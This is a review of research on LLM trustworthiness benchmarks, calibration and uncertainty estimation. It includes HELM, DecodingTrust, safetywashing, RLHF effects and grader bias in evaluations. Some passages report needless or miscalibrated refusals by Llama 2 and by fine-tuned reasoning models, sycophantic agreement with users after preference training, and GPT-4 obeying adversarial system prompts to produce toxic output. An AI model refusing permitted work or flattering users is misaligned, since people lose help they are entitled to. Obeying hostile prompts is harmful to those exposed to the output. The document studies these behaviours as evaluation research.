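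The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied from task to task. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, which tests fairly similar abilities, more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. The two most accurate models on HellaSwag, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, were right 81.5% and 81.1% of the time but had expected calibration errors of 0.286 and 0.341.

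These two models must often have been underconfident. A model that is right 81.5% of the time can be overconfident by at most 18.5 percentage points on average, because confidence can't exceed 100%. An ECE of 0.286 exceeds that limit by 0.101, so at least that much of it must come from answers on which confidence was too low.

This may also explain why the correlation changes sign. An increase in accuracy widens the gap between confidence and accuracy if models are underconfident on a task, and narrows it if they are overconfident. ECE measures the size of each gap but not its direction, so the scores alone can't confirm this explanation.

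A calibration score means little unless the task is named, because the same model could be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. Cohere's model had an ECE of 0.341 on HellaSwag but only 0.06 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that the relationship between accuracy and calibration also depends on the metric. Among chat models tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with a good Brier score. Its correlation with a low root-mean-square calibration error, a relative of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them, was only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

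The Brier score tracks accuracy so closely because it combines calibration error with a second component that depends on accuracy. If one model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is suitable for comparing calibration methods on one model but highly misleading as a measure of calibration across models.

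They recommend calibration error instead, which is reasonable if the evaluator also reports discrimination. But Yang and colleagues found that calibration error can also track accuracy, so the 20.1% figure may not hold for other models and other ways of eliciting confidence.

### Better on ordinary prompts, worse on hostile ones

Wang and colleagues tested models from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness (to adversarial inputs, to unfamiliar inputs and to misleading examples in the prompt). Overconfidence isn't one of the eight, though they mention that earlier researchers had tested it. The test closest to calibration checks whether a model answers "I do not know" when asked about events after its training data ends. GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5.

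DecodingTrust tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, first on standard benchmarks and then with prompts designed to mislead them. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on the standard benchmarks. On ordinary prompts, the probability of toxic output stayed below 32% for both models, much lower than for an older GPT-3 model without post-training.

Wang and colleagues then changed the system prompt, the instructions an application's developer places before the conversation. With adversarial system prompts, the probability of toxic output rose to almost 100%, and GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also agreed with stereotypes more often when instructed in the system prompt to be biased against a particular group. They suggest that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

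This is evidence against the idea that greater capability makes a model trustworthy. A model that follows instructions well is more useful to everyone who prompts it, including people who want it to misbehave.

### Are more aligned models more trustworthy?

Liu and colleagues looked for a link between trustworthiness and alignment in eight of their 29 sub-categories. In mid-2023 they tested six models, which they ordered from unaligned to heavily aligned based on developers' statements about training. The original GPT-3 (davinci) and Meta's small OPT-1.3B were at the unaligned end, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's FLAN-T5 were in the middle, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were at the heavily aligned end. Language models wrote many of the test questions, and GPT-4 judged many of the answers.

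More aligned models tend to do better overall, but unevenly. ChatGPT and GPT-4 refused nearly all of 984 unsafe requests. GPT-4 was also the best at choosing a correct answer over a made-up one. But when 361 questions invited the models to apply a stereotype to women, even GPT-4 refused less than 60% of the time. The write-up is inconsistent on this test, because the main text reports that refusals largely rose with alignment, while a chart caption describes GPT-4 as doing especially badly.

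Alignment made no clear difference to how often models reproduced copyrighted text. Liu and colleagues gave the models passages from the first Harry Potter book and compared their continuations with the real text. The continuations were nearly identical to it almost 20% of the time for davinci and 18% for GPT-4. They suggest that copying depends more on whether the book was in the training data than on alignment.

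A model could score well on the misuse tests because it was too weak to do the task. When asked to make up bad stories about a celebrity, davinci wrote unrelated nonsense, which GPT-4 counted as a refusal. Davinci and OPT-1.3B therefore beat text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5 in three of the four tests. In the fourth, on extreme political propaganda, the ranking was almost the reverse of what alignment would predict, because the more aligned models could write the arguments and often did. Liu and colleagues sensibly conclude that training a model to follow instructions, without also training it to be trustworthy, can make misuse easier.

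Their robustness test has a similar problem. They asked each model whether a sentence made sense, asked again after adding typing errors, and checked whether the two answers agreed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did surprisingly badly, mostly because they replied that the misspelt sentence didn't make sense, which is a defensible answer for a sentence that ends "terriblly todayu".

The six models also differ in size, age and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment. In a cleaner experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on safe answers to unsafe prompts. GPT-4 rated the new model's answers better in 71% of the test cases and the original's better in 13%. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, made much less difference, with GPT-4 rating the result better in 38% of cases and the earlier version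 better in 32%. GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so part of the improvement may be a closer match to GPT-4's own judgments.

### A miscalibration test without right answers

Liu and colleagues tested three of the models for miscalibration by comparing each model's stated confidence with its internal confidence. They reused their stereotype questions and prompted each model to give a percentage for every option.

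Token probabilities were directly available for text-davinci-003. They were not available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so each was asked every question 20 times, and the share of replies that chose each option was used instead. The score was the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was smallest for text-davinci-003, the least aligned of the three.

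A match between stated and internal confidence doesn't establish calibration. A model that chose the stereotype every time, with both at 100%, would show a perfect match. Liu and colleagues report that the models could be "confidently unfair".

The ranking is also uncertain because the workaround estimates probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4 from only 20 replies. If a model's true probability for an option is 50%, its share of 20 replies will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Such errors tend to increase the measured distance for these two models. They are smaller when a model nearly always chooses the same option, as often happened here.

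### TrustLLM and TrustGen

TrustLLM, a 2024 test battery by Sun and colleagues, tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets across six dimensions. *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 review, reports that TrustLLM found a positive correlation between trustworthiness and utility. Models that were good at tasks such as classifying stereotypes or working out whether one sentence follows from another tended to be more trustworthy. Proprietary models generally did better than open ones.

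Some of this correlation is unsurprising, since a model needs to understand language to recognise a stereotype or a false premise. Caution can also raise a model's trustworthiness score while making it less useful, as Llama 2's needless refusals show. A model that refused everything would score well on a test of only harmful requests.

Fixed datasets become less useful over time because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and developers can tune their models to the questions. Huang and colleagues built TrustGen to avoid this. One part of the system collects source material, another turns it into test cases, and a third varies the wording and format so that models can't rely on having seen a particular phrasing.

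In the 2025 results, the gap between the leading models was narrower than in TrustLLM, and some open models now matched or beat proprietary ones. But fresh questions make progress harder to track. A model's score may change between rounds of testing because the new questions are easier or harder than the old ones.

### Which trustworthiness scores track capability?

If more capable models do better on trustworthiness tests, the tests may largely be measuring capability. To check this, Ren and colleagues ran 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. That sum accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark results, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each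 safety test.

The table shows a selection of the results. A positive correlation means that more capable models were safer by the test's own measure.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Robustness to altered text | 65.5% |
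| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. Developers could therefore train a larger model, report better scores on these tests and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

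Tests under the same heading can correlate with capability in opposite directions, as ETHICS and the sycophancy test do under machine ethics. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores rise with capability on tests of moral knowledge but not on tests of behavioural tendencies, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations. A dimension score that averages both kinds of test could stay the same while models become more knowledgeable about ethics and more sycophantic.

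A high correlation means that a better score is weak evidence of any separate work on safety. The quality being measured can still matter, because people are better off with a model that avoids common misconceptions, whatever the reason. The correlations come from models available in 2024, which ranged from tiny to fairly large, and they could differ among today's leading models.

### Testing the same model before and after training

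Comparisons between different models can't separate the effect of training from that of size or data. A better design is to test the same model before and after training. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this with four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses in a dataset of about 100,000 human comparisons, then applied one of two standard methods that also learn from the rejected responses. Most of their tests came from DecodingTrust.

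On average, the rate at which models failed to recognise immoral actions fell by 31%, from 56.8% to about 39%. But agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity hardly changed. Li and colleagues point out that 5.7% of the preferred responses in the training data were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones.

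The models could have improved in ethics and become more prone to stereotyping simply because they learned to say yes more often. All 983 actions in the ethics test were morally wrong, so the models passed by saying yes when asked whether an action was against human morality. In the stereotype test, they failed by saying yes. Li and colleagues attribute the stereotyping to a tendency to agree with users. Adding some innocent actions to the ethics test would have shown whether the models' moral judgement had improved.

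Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, made a similar comparison for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-following versions. The reasoning models had been trained by fine-tuning on written reasoning, by reinforcement learning, or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's output. In the main comparison, the ordinary version solved 49.8% of a set of maths problems and the reasoning version solved 70.8%.

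The table gives averages under ordinary prompts, without any attempt to mislead the model.

| Measure | Ordinary models | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct ethical judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals of ethical questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
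| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

Most of the changes are for the worse, but fine-tuned models gave slightly fewer stereotyped responses, and distilled models were better at privacy. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal personal data, distilled models leaked it 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for ordinary models and 82.7% for fine-tuned ones.

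The study's main chart shows a decline in all six dimensions, but it combines results from different kinds of training. The safety result comes from distilled models, the stereotyping result from reinforcement learning, and the other four from fine-tuning. The separate results are more useful to a developer who has chosen one kind of training.

The last two rows of the table are the closest the study comes to measuring calibration. A model that refused appropriately would answer the ethical questions and decline many of those about later events. Fine-tuned models refused most of both. Distilled models showed the reverse of the appropriate pattern, refusing almost a third of the ethical questions but only 8.2% of those about later events. Kini and colleagues call such behaviour miscalibrated refusal, but they didn't measure the models' confidence. The ethics figures for fine-tuned models also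 need caution, because correct judgements and refusals add up to more than 100%, possibly because the grading counted some replies as both.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from drift, meaning how far training shifts a model's output probabilities from those of the ordinary version. Among their 1.5-billion-parameter models, the fine-tuned one drifted furthest on every type of prompt, which fits its poor results. But on the ordinary toxicity prompts, the distilled model drifted slightly further than the one trained with reinforcement learning, even though distilled models were much less toxic on average. Kini and colleagues describe drift as a warning sign and don't claim to have shown that it causes the decline.

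Both studies used fairly small open models and training that didn't target most of the qualities they tested. Developers of leading models often add specific safety training, so these effects may differ in size in those models. But the results refute the general claim that preference training or better reasoning makes a model more trustworthy in every dimension.

### Why one trust score can mislead

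When two models answer the same questions with the same prompts and grader, a score difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that they really differ under those conditions. Combining scores from several dimensions into one requires judging how much each dimension matters.

An average across dimensions can hide losses on most of them, as results from Kini and colleagues show. They scored models out of 100, with higher being better, on absence of toxicity, absence of stereotypes, correct ethical judgements, and privacy when the prompt includes examples of refusal. The distilled models average 79.1 across these four scores and the ordinary models 78.5, even though the distilled models are worse on three of the four. Their large gain in privacy outweighs their losses on the other three.

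Both groups leak most of the personal data when prompts simply ask for it. Using those prompts for the privacy score instead changes the averages to 62.6 for the ordinary models and 60.1 for the distilled ones, which reverses their order.

Liang and colleagues reported win rates to avoid averaging different units. A model's win rate on a metric is the share of comparisons it wins against other models on the same task. Win rates put all tasks on one scale but ignore the size of each win. In the accuracy win rate, the OpenAI model's lead of 0.4 percentage points on one set of factual questions counted as much as its lead of more than 25 points on TruthfulQA.

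They also ranked the models separately on each metric, which preserved some useful disagreements between the rankings. T0++ was the most toxic of the 30 models in these comparisons but among the three least gender-biased. A company that runs a public chatbot and one that screens job applications could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

Neither company could tell from HELM alone how its own product would behave. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that need no knowledge of the system around the model. In a product, the model may have a long system prompt, a search tool and an output filter, and the questions come from the product's own users. Wang and colleagues found that the system prompt alone can change the results drastically. To find out how often its product fails, a company has to test the whole system on the kinds of questions its users ask.

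## How methods for estimating uncertainty compare

A calibration score tests confidence estimates, and evaluators can get those estimates from the same model in several ways. HELM used the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, while other studies have asked the model how sure it was. Uncertainty quantification is any method that turns a model's outputs or internal states into a score of confidence or uncertainty.

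Estimating uncertainty is fairly easy for a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, because the program gives a probability to every label on a fixed list. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why it is harder for language models. A language model's possible answers don't form a fixed list, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for every token instead of one set for the whole answer.

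### Token probabilities

The cheapest method uses probabilities that the model has already computed. Their product, the probability of the whole answer, penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12, even if both are equally likely to be true. The usual correction is the geometric mean:

confidence = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

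where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. This gives 0.9 for both answers. Its inverse is the perplexity, which many papers use as an uncertainty score.

Using token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but it only works if the developer's interface returns them, and some don't. It also measures uncertainty about wording, which can differ from uncertainty about meaning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang et al.) gives the example of an opinion question. All the model's answers took the same side, but its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, so an uncertainty score based on them would be high.

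### Verbalised confidence

Another method is to ask the model to give a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model that produces text and adds only a few tokens.

A model can express doubt through hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Evaluators turn these hedges into a number by asking a second model how certain the answer sounds. In another method, usually called P(True), evaluators ask the original model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the confidence. This requires access to token probabilities.

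Liu and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities. A model may write "90%" mainly because people in its training text tend to sound that confident.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A model is presumably more confident when it gives the same answer every time than when its answers vary. Evaluators can therefore estimate its confidence by asking the same question several times with random sampling switched on. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the share of samples that choose the same letter.

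Free text needs an extra step, because differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Semantic entropy handles this as follows:

1. The model answers the question several times, say ten.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs, and puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other.
3. The evaluator estimates the probability of each meaning, either from its share of the samples or from the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group.
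4. The evaluator computes the entropy of these probabilities, using natural logarithms.

Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia. Six of the ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

The entropy is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. With ten samples, it can range from 0, when all the answers have the same meaning, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when they all differ in meaning.

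The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If six samples had been Sydney and three Canberra, the entropy would still be 0.90. If all ten had been Sydney, there would be one group with probability 1, and the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value and the same as for ten correct answers. Taking a hundred samples wouldn't help if the model consistently answered Sydney.

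Liang and colleagues show a case like this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its sampled answers to a maths question agreed on the wrong result, even though there were signs of uncertainty inside the model.

Sampling takes a lot of compute. For ten samples, the model has to generate ten answers, and grouping them can take up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions. But the versions that count samples don't require access to the model's internals.

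### Probes on hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes for a token at one of its layers, before the final layer turns them into token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. Researchers build a probe by having the model answer questions with known answers, recording the hidden states, labeling each answer right or wrong, and fitting the classifier to the labels.

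Once trained, a probe takes almost no compute to run. But it needs access to the model's internals, so outside users of a commercial model usually can't use one. It also needs labelled data, and a probe trained on trivia questions may learn signs of error that don't carry over to law or medicine.

Liang and colleagues order methods by the stage of the model's computation at which they measure uncertainty. The earliest stage is the updates that individual network components make to the hidden state, followed by the hidden state itself, the token probabilities and the meanings of the sampled answers. Each stage is computed from the one before, so it can lose information but not add any. For example, many phrasings can share one meaning, so the phrasing can't be recovered from the meaning.

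One experiment tested how much information from earlier stages of a model's computation helps probes predict correctness on three question sets. The first probe was trained only on the meanings of 20 sampled answers, and each later one added information from an earlier stage. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.871 with meanings alone to 0.884 with token probabilities, 0.908 with hidden states and 0.910 with component updates. On MMLU, it rose only from 0.796 to 0.807.

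The gains from adding internal information to sampling are real but small. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which sampling is worst at detecting. Every probe also had the 20 samples, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe on hidden states can replace sampling.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds a set of answers from a score that another method supplies. If a developer wants 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions, the set should contain the right answer 90% of the time.

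1. The developer collects 99 calibration questions with known answers.
2. For each question, the developer computes a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. High scores mean that the model did badly.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off. With n questions and a tolerated error rate α, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
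4. For a new question, the developer scores every option in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a question whose options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee has a short proof. Including the new question, there are 100 questions, and each has a score for its right answer. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. (Ties can only raise the coverage.) The proof doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, so a bad model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets will be large.

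Questions drawn at random from one population are exchangeable. If the developer calibrates on questions from doctors and then opens the system to patients, the guarantee no longer applies.

Even when the coverage guarantee applies, it holds only on average across questions. If 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, a method can reach 90% coverage overall with 95% on the easy questions and only 70% on the hard ones.

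In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) note that the size of the set of answers can measure uncertainty, but that methods built for multiple-choice questions adapt poorly to free text. Free text has no list of options to score. A developer can score sampled answers instead, but if none of them is right, the set won't contain the right answer at any cut-off.

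The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | Access | Extra cost per question | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | No |
| Stated number | Text | A few tokens | No |
| Hedges scored by a second model | Text | One call to the second model | No |
| Agreement among samples | Text, plus token probabilities in some versions | Several full answers and their comparison | No |
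| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Yes |
| Conformal prediction | Whatever the underlying score needs | Scoring every candidate answer | Yes |

### Eighty models on the same exam

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison by number of models, in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models, with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of 12,032 questions on subjects from physics to law.

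Tao and colleagues compared three methods that need only one response. They used a single prompt to ask each model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to tell it to hedge if it was unsure. The first method used the stated confidence. The second took the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the response. For the third, they removed the stated confidence and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how certain the rest of the response sounded.

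On average, hedging beat the next-best method by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. Individual results varied a lot, as this selection shows.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: tokens / number / hedges | AUROC: tokens / number / hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 / 0.176 / 0.166 | 0.684 / 0.748 / 0.748 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 77.4% | 0.164 / 0.081 / 0.097 | 0.703 / 0.790 / 0.774 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.219 / 0.075 / 0.064 | 0.640 / 0.578 / 0.601 |
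| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.694 / 0.782 / 0.298 | 0.514 / 0.513 / 0.754 |

Token probabilities gave the lowest calibration error for GPT-4.1, and stated numbers gave the lowest for Grok 3. Hedging had by far its largest advantage on Gemma 3 1B, a tiny model that got most questions wrong.

According to Tao and colleagues, hedging separates right answers from wrong ones so well for small models because these models often fail to follow the instructions. The second model scores such responses as very uncertain, and most of them are wrong, so the score predicts errors even though the small model expressed no doubt. This probably inflates hedging's average lead. For a strong model such as GPT-4.1, hedges and stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones equally well.

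The evaluators also dropped about 17% of responses on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. Reasoning models often ran out of space before answering. If this happened mostly on hard questions, the remaining responses overstate their accuracy, which may partly explain the 91.5% for Phi-4-reasoning.

### Do more accurate models know more about their errors?

Tao and colleagues conclude that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was 67% accurate, well below GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, but it was among the best on uncertainty with all three methods. Phi-4-reasoning was much more accurate and had a low ECE, but the AUROC for its stated confidence numbers was 0.578, not far above chance.

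Larger and more accurate models still tend to be better calibrated. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 24.8% for the smallest model to 69.7% for the 32-billion-parameter one, while the ECE of the models' stated confidence fell from 0.663 to 0.228.

Most of that fall in ECE seems to come from higher accuracy, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence stays the same. If these models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was about 91% for the smallest and 93% for the largest. The larger models' confidence scores also separated correct from incorrect answers better, with AUROC rising from 0.526 to 0.689.

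Performance also depended on the subject. With hedging, AUROC was more than 10% higher on maths, physics, biology and health than on law, history, philosophy and psychology.

### What sampling adds

Tao and colleagues left repeated sampling out of their main comparison because it takes more computation and because they wanted the uncertainty of one particular response. In an appendix, they tested it on Qwen3 models, using the share of ten further samples that agreed with the original answer as the measure of confidence. On every full-precision model, it had the lowest ECE of the methods tested. For the 32-billion-parameter model, its ECE was 0.082 and its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.218 and 0.705 for hedging. Hedging had a higher AUROC than repeated sampling on the three smallest models.

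Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, also found that agreement between sampled answers works well for estimating uncertainty. They compared 21 methods on five models, using trivia questions, maths word problems and programming tasks. The two best methods overall, Deg and EigV, both measure how similar each pair of sampled answers is. Deg then averages these similarities, while EigV uses them to estimate how many distinct meanings the answers have. But the results varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

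Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores. Lower scores aren't necessarily better, because a model that became more consistent without becoming more accurate would also get them.

Abbasli and colleagues found that the best method for one model can be the worst for another. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they asked models to reason and then rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high". Of the five methods tested, this gave the lowest ECE for Mistral 7B (0.097) but the highest for GPT-4o (0.365). Asking for reasoning before the rating lowered DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.153 to 0.073 but raised GPT-5.2's from 0.342 to 0.391.

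They also tested temperature scaling, which rescales a model's confidences by one number fitted on separate data. For Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the ECE from 0.539 to 0.016. The AUROC stayed at 0.617 because the method keeps the order of the confidences. For Llama 3.1 8B, temperature scaling worsened the ECE from 0.197 to 0.437.

### One response or the model's ability

Suppose a model solves a certain maths problem on 70% of its attempts. Before an attempt, 70% is the best forecast of success. After the attempt, the response is either right or wrong, so a perfect checker would give it a confidence of 100% or 0%.

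Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call these two targets capability and response. Response calibration compares confidence with whether one response is right. Capability calibration compares it with μ, the share of the model's responses to a question that would be right if it answered over and over. For confidences given before the model answers, the two Brier scores are related by

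expected response Brier = capability Brier + average of μ(1 − μ).

The last term is the part of the Brier score that remains even when the forecast is honest. In the maths example, a forecast of 0.7 has a capability Brier score of 0 and an expected response Brier score of 0.21.

The choice of target matters when a system can try more than once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability μ, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. When μ is 0.3, at least one of four attempts succeeds 76% of the time. Someone who judged the model by a single response would predict 0% if that response failed and 100% if it succeeded.

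On a set of 500 maths problems, Yang and colleagues compared such single-response predictions with those of a probe trained to estimate μ. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error for a single attempt was 0.054 with the single response and 0.047 with the probe. For 64 attempts, the error was 0.154 with the single response and 0.013 with the probe.

Estimates of μ can also show where extra attempts would help most. A second attempt matters only if the first fails, so it raises the chance of success by μ(1 − μ). That is 9 percentage points when μ is 0.9, 21 points when it is 0.3, and nothing when it is 0. A company with a limited budget should therefore use second attempts on questions of middling difficulty before easy or hopeless ones. Yang and colleagues found that using a probe's estimates of μ to allocate attempts in this way consistently solved more problems than giving every question the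 same number of attempts.

The comparison is a little unfair to response confidence, which was not designed to predict the result of 64 attempts. Yang and colleagues themselves say that response calibration is the better choice for deciding whether to accept a particular answer. For example, a doctor reading a chatbot's diagnosis needs to know whether that diagnosis is right, and the chatbot's average success on the question is only a starting point.

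In their comparison, the best method again differed between models. They estimated μ from 100 responses per question and tested three models on seven datasets. On AIME, a hard maths competition, the confidence that Qwen3-8B stated before answering had a capability Brier score of 0.409, worse than the 0.280 expected from random numbers, while a probe scored 0.058. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the stated confidence scored 0.058 and the probe 0.097.

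Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty about a question, since it summarises many possible answers, but evaluators usually test whether it predicts the correctness of one answer. A method can do poorly on that test partly because it measures uncertainty about the question rather than confidence in that answer.

### How a grader can pick the winner

Computing AUROC requires knowing which answers are right. Multiple-choice questions make this trivial, which is a strength of the 80-model study. For free-text answers, researchers have often relied on word overlap with a reference answer.

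ROUGE-L, a common example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of each text that this sequence covers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris", only one of the answer's nine words matches, and the score is 0.2. With the commonly used threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong. If the reference is "12 March 1921" and the model writes "12 March 1912", the score is 0.67 and the wrong answer counts as right.

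Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that the effect of a grader's mistakes on AUROC depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty scores. Random mistakes unrelated to the scores add noise and pull every AUROC towards 0.5, but don't favour any method. Mistakes related to the scores systematically help some methods and hurt others.

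Answer length can make a grader's marks agree with a confidence score whether or not the answers are true. Word-overlap graders tend to mark long answers wrong, and confidence measured as the product of token probabilities tends to be low for long answers.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model gives 100 answers: 25 short and right, 25 long and right, 25 short and wrong, and 25 long and wrong. Method L uses only length and labels long answers uncertain. Method S rates 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones as confident, regardless of length. The faulty grader marks every long answer wrong and grades the short ones correctly.

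| Method | AUROC with correct labels | AUROC with the faulty grader |
|---|---|---|
| L (length only) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| S (real signal) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With correct labels, Method L is no better than a coin flip. With the faulty grader, it wins comfortably.

Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, on four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. One method, the length of the answer, did fairly well with graders based on word overlap or on the similarity of numerical text representations, but came last when language models did the grading. Of the graders, the language models agreed most closely with human annotators, who checked 450 answers.

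Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE-L with GPT-4o-mini as a grader on two models and three datasets. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the choice of grader reversed the order of two well-known methods:

| Method | AUROC with ROUGE-L | AUROC with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The reported 45.9% fall for perplexity is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the fall is 31%, which is still enough to move perplexity from apparently excellent to poor.

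In another test, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing their content. After four repetitions, the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

The two audits disagree about whether answer length is itself a useful signal. Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy and well above the 0.635 of perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B, length was further behind, at 0.721 against 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity. Wrong answers may be longer for some models but not others. Either way, a new method should beat answer length before anyone credits it with detecting uncertainty.

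These audits also cast doubt on some results from Abbasli and colleagues, who graded free-text answers with BLEU, another word-overlap score, and a threshold of 0.3. GPT-4's average BLEU score on TriviaQA was 0.721 with short example answers and 0.051 when it reasoned first. The score probably fell because longer responses overlapped less with the short references. If so, the grader marked many correct answers wrong, and part of the apparent miscalibration comes from the grading.

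Language models are better graders, but they make mistakes too. Janiak and colleagues had people label 200 answers, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L. They deliberately included cases where the two graders disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to grade answers and to estimate uncertainty could bring the problem back, because the same error may lead the model to express high confidence in a false claim and to mark it correct. They recommend checking any such grader against human labels before using it on a new task.

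### From short questions to long answers

A sound comparison shows which method best separates right answers from wrong ones, or is best calibrated, for the particular models, questions and prompts tested. The evidence for measuring agreement among a model's sampled answers is fairly strong, since this method did well in studies with different tasks and metrics. No method was best in every comparison, so developers should test the candidates on the model and kinds of questions they plan to use.

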